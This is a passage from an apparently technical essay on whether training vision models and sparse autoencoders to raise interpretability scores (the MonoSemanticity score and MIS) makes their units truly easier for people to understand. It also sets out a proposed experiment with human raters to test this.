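In *MonoLoss*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained directly on the MonoSemanticity score. This score is easier to train on than the MIS because it weights images by activation instead of picking a fixed set of top images. The original calculation compared every pair of images, which took nearly 19 minutes for 50,000 images. They found an exact shortcut that takes 0.9 seconds. It sums the images' embeddings, weighted by activation, and gets the sum over all pairs from the squared length of the total.

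During training, the program computes the score within each batch and averages it over the active units. It subtracts this average from 1, multiplies the result by a constant that sets how strongly training favors higher scores, and adds that to the usual loss. In SAEs with 8,192 units, the extra calculation made an epoch only about 4% longer.

The table shows results for one type of SAE on the Open Images test set. R² is the share of variance in the original activations that the SAE reproduces:

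| Network whose activations the SAE learned | R² without the added loss | R² with it | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.361 | 0.514 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.445 | 0.554 |
| ViT trained on labeled photographs | 0.678 | 0.645 | 0.137 | 0.424 |

The score rose substantially, and the SAEs lost little of the original information. Class purity, the share of a unit's activating images that belong to the unit's most common ImageNet class, also improved in all 12 combinations of network and SAE type. The largest gain was from 0.152 to 0.723.

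Class purity is useful evidence because it relies on labels instead of image similarity. But purity can rise when a unit activates less often, and a unit that activates on a single image has a purity of 100%.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also fine-tuned two classifiers with the added loss. At first, the model kept its score high by overfitting to a fixed subset of images. They solved this by inserting a new layer before the classifier's output and applying the loss to that layer's units. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.34% to 80.93% at the strongest of four settings, but fell slightly at the other three. CLIP's accuracy hardly changed. The loss therefore did little harm to accuracy, but the evidence that it improved accuracy is weak.

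Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used no human raters in their evaluations. People had tested the MonoSemanticity score before, but on units from SAEs that had not been trained to raise it. The team acknowledges that the score depends on the quality of the embeddings, and suggests combining several models in future work to ensure that gains reflect real consistency.

### How the score could rise without better understanding

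**Units stop activating.** This route has the most direct evidence. When the added loss was strongest, nearly 40% of the units in the SigLIP2 SAE dropped to a score of zero. The loss was then 3.5 times as strong as it was for the SigLIP2 results in the table, and the SAE for the labeled ViT lost few units even at that strength. In a fine-tuned classifier, the unit ranked tenth activated on 2,837 images without the loss and on 73 with it. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the unit had become specific to similar images. They may be right, but a unit can also look more specific because it has stopped detecting some of what it used to detect.

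The formula helps explain the silent units. A unit that activates on no more than one image in a batch has no pairs to compare, so the program leaves it out of the average. If nine units score 0.5 and a tenth scores 0.1, the average is 0.46, and silencing the tenth raises it to 0.50. The published SAE scores aren't inflated this way, because they count silent units as zero. The MIS would be, because it leaves out constant units. Anyone who trains on the MIS should count constant units as 0.5.

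**Training on the score could shift computation into parts of the model the score doesn't cover.** The MIS survey leaves out each model's first and last layers. It also averages each channel over all image positions, although the next layer receives the whole map. A channel could therefore have a clear average while its spatial pattern carries information the score misses. No study has shown that training on a score causes this shift. But the scored part of a model can be small. In the fine-tuning experiment, the loss covered only one layer, which was added to a network that had already learned its task. Researchers can also deliberately change a unit's top-activating images while keeping the model's behavior nearly the same.

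**Training could leave units with mixed responses at moderate activations.** Because the MIS covers only the extremes of a unit's range, a unit could respond to one clear theme there and to a mixture everywhere else. Ordinary SAE units can already look like this. In one example from Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, a unit's strongest activations were for polar bears and ice, while weaker ones included sports and food. After training with their loss, the same unit responded mostly to bears at every level. Unlike the MIS, the MonoSemanticity score covers all activating images, so it discourages such mixtures. It is still conjecture that training on the MIS would make them more common, but people's poor results with less extreme queries make this a serious concern.

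**The negative images become more uniform.** People and programs can both succeed by elimination, so training could raise the MIS without making the positive images any clearer. If a unit's top images have a similarity of 0.35 to each other and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.1, its MIS is 0.83. If training then raised the similarity among the bottom images to 0.5, the MIS would rise to 0.98. The MonoSemanticity score doesn't use negative images, so the experiments with it can't show whether this would happen.

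**Units become simpler.** The network could replace complex detectors with detectors for colors and textures. Indirect evidence for this comes from the early peak in a ResNet-50's MIS and the high scores of some badly damaged pruned networks. People might understand such units very well, so their scores would rise too, but the units would no longer do the difficult part of the task. Comparing networks of equal accuracy helps detect this, unless unscored units now do the difficult part.

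**Many units could learn the same easy theme.** The MIS scores each unit separately, so a layer with fifty clear dog detectors would score very well. The example images from Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues give only a faint hint of this, with the units ranked 9th and 46th after training both responding to jellyfish. Some overlap is unsurprising among 8,192 units. SemanticLens includes a redundancy measure that could test for this problem properly.

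### Changing units without training on the score

A score is more useful as a check if it isn't used in training. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) makes units clearer without any training. Its program collects the image regions that activate a unit most and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each activation. If dogs and violins activate the unit through different earlier units, the contributions form separate clusters. The program then splits the unit into one subunit per cluster and divides the incoming weights among them. The subunits' values always add up to the original unit's value, so the network's output stays the same for every image.

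Bağcı and colleagues report that the subunits are more coherent than the original units in several models, including DINOv2. Because the network still computes the same function, the gain can't come from shifting computation to other parts of the network or replacing complex features with simple ones. A higher score therefore need not reflect any change in what a network computes, since part of the score depends on how researchers divide the network into units.

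Training can also aim at a different property. Colin and colleagues suggest locality, which DINOv3's training already encourages, and agreement with people about broad categories. Agreement on fine perceptual differences did not predict how well people understood a model. For language models, *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* trains SAEs with labeled concepts, which ties units to human labels instead of a learned similarity. The method only works for concepts that someone has labeled.

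A network can also become easier to analyze without scoring higher. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained vision transformers with a loss that encourages spatial organization among the units. The parts that caused a given behavior became more concentrated, but single neurons did not become more specific to one concept. Ranka and colleagues conclude that scores for single neurons can miss real gains. Training a network only to raise such a score would not encourage those gains.

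### A test with new raters

Researchers could settle much of this by training three versions of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each from several random starting points. The first would use the ordinary loss, and the second would add the smooth MIS to it. The third would add the same term, but with the DreamSim embeddings shuffled among the photographs so that the term contains no real information about similarity. If the third version improves as much as the second, the cause is probably a side effect such as sparser activations.

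The versions must have the same accuracy, because less accurate networks tend to have a higher MIS. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs give a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points at 80% accuracy, so a match within 0.3 points would be reasonable. If the added loss lowers accuracy, the right comparison is with an earlier, equally accurate checkpoint of the ordinary network.

New raters would then do the forced-choice task, with explanation images and queries taken from photographs the networks did not train on, because the MonoSemanticity experiments ran into overfitting. The units should be a random sample from all layers, including those the loss did not cover, and constant units should count as 50%.

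Suppose training raises the average MIS from 0.85 to 0.93. If the relation in IMI still held, people's scores would rise by about 6.4 percentage points. The study should be able to detect half that gain, in case the relation has only weakened. With the spread of scores assumed earlier, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 490 units per network, with ten answers per unit. That would take about 120 people per network and cost $340 at the IMI rate. Running both the usual task and one with less extreme queries on all three versions would cost about $2,100 before fees and rejected responses.

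The test should include the clicking task from Colin and colleagues because that task has no negative images. DISTS could provide a second automated score, and so could the score from Filus and Pokuciński if the experiment used SAEs.

| Check | Result in favor of training on the MIS | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| New raters, usual task | Scores rise by about 6 points | The MIS rises but people's scores don't |
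| DISTS in place of DreamSim | The score also rises | Only the DreamSim score rises |
| Queries from the 95th and 99th percentiles | People do better here too | The gain disappears |
| Clicking task | People click more accurately | No improvement, or a decline |
| Units and layers outside the loss | People understand them as well as before | They become harder, or more units fall silent |

The first two checks test the proxy, and the next two test the task it is based on. If people improve on the usual task but not with less extreme queries or in the clicking task, the MIS predicted human choices correctly, but training only made the units better suited to the forced-choice format. Improvement on every check would be strong evidence that the units are easier to understand.

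Researchers should repeat the comparison with the added loss at several strengths, since a weak loss might help where a strong one fails. Plotting human scores against the MIS would show where the two begin to diverge. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest using additional human answers to fine-tune the similarity model, DreamSim. Answers about units from beyond the point of divergence would be especially useful, because they would include examples of the DreamSim errors that training had exploited. The improved score would then need its own test with new raters.
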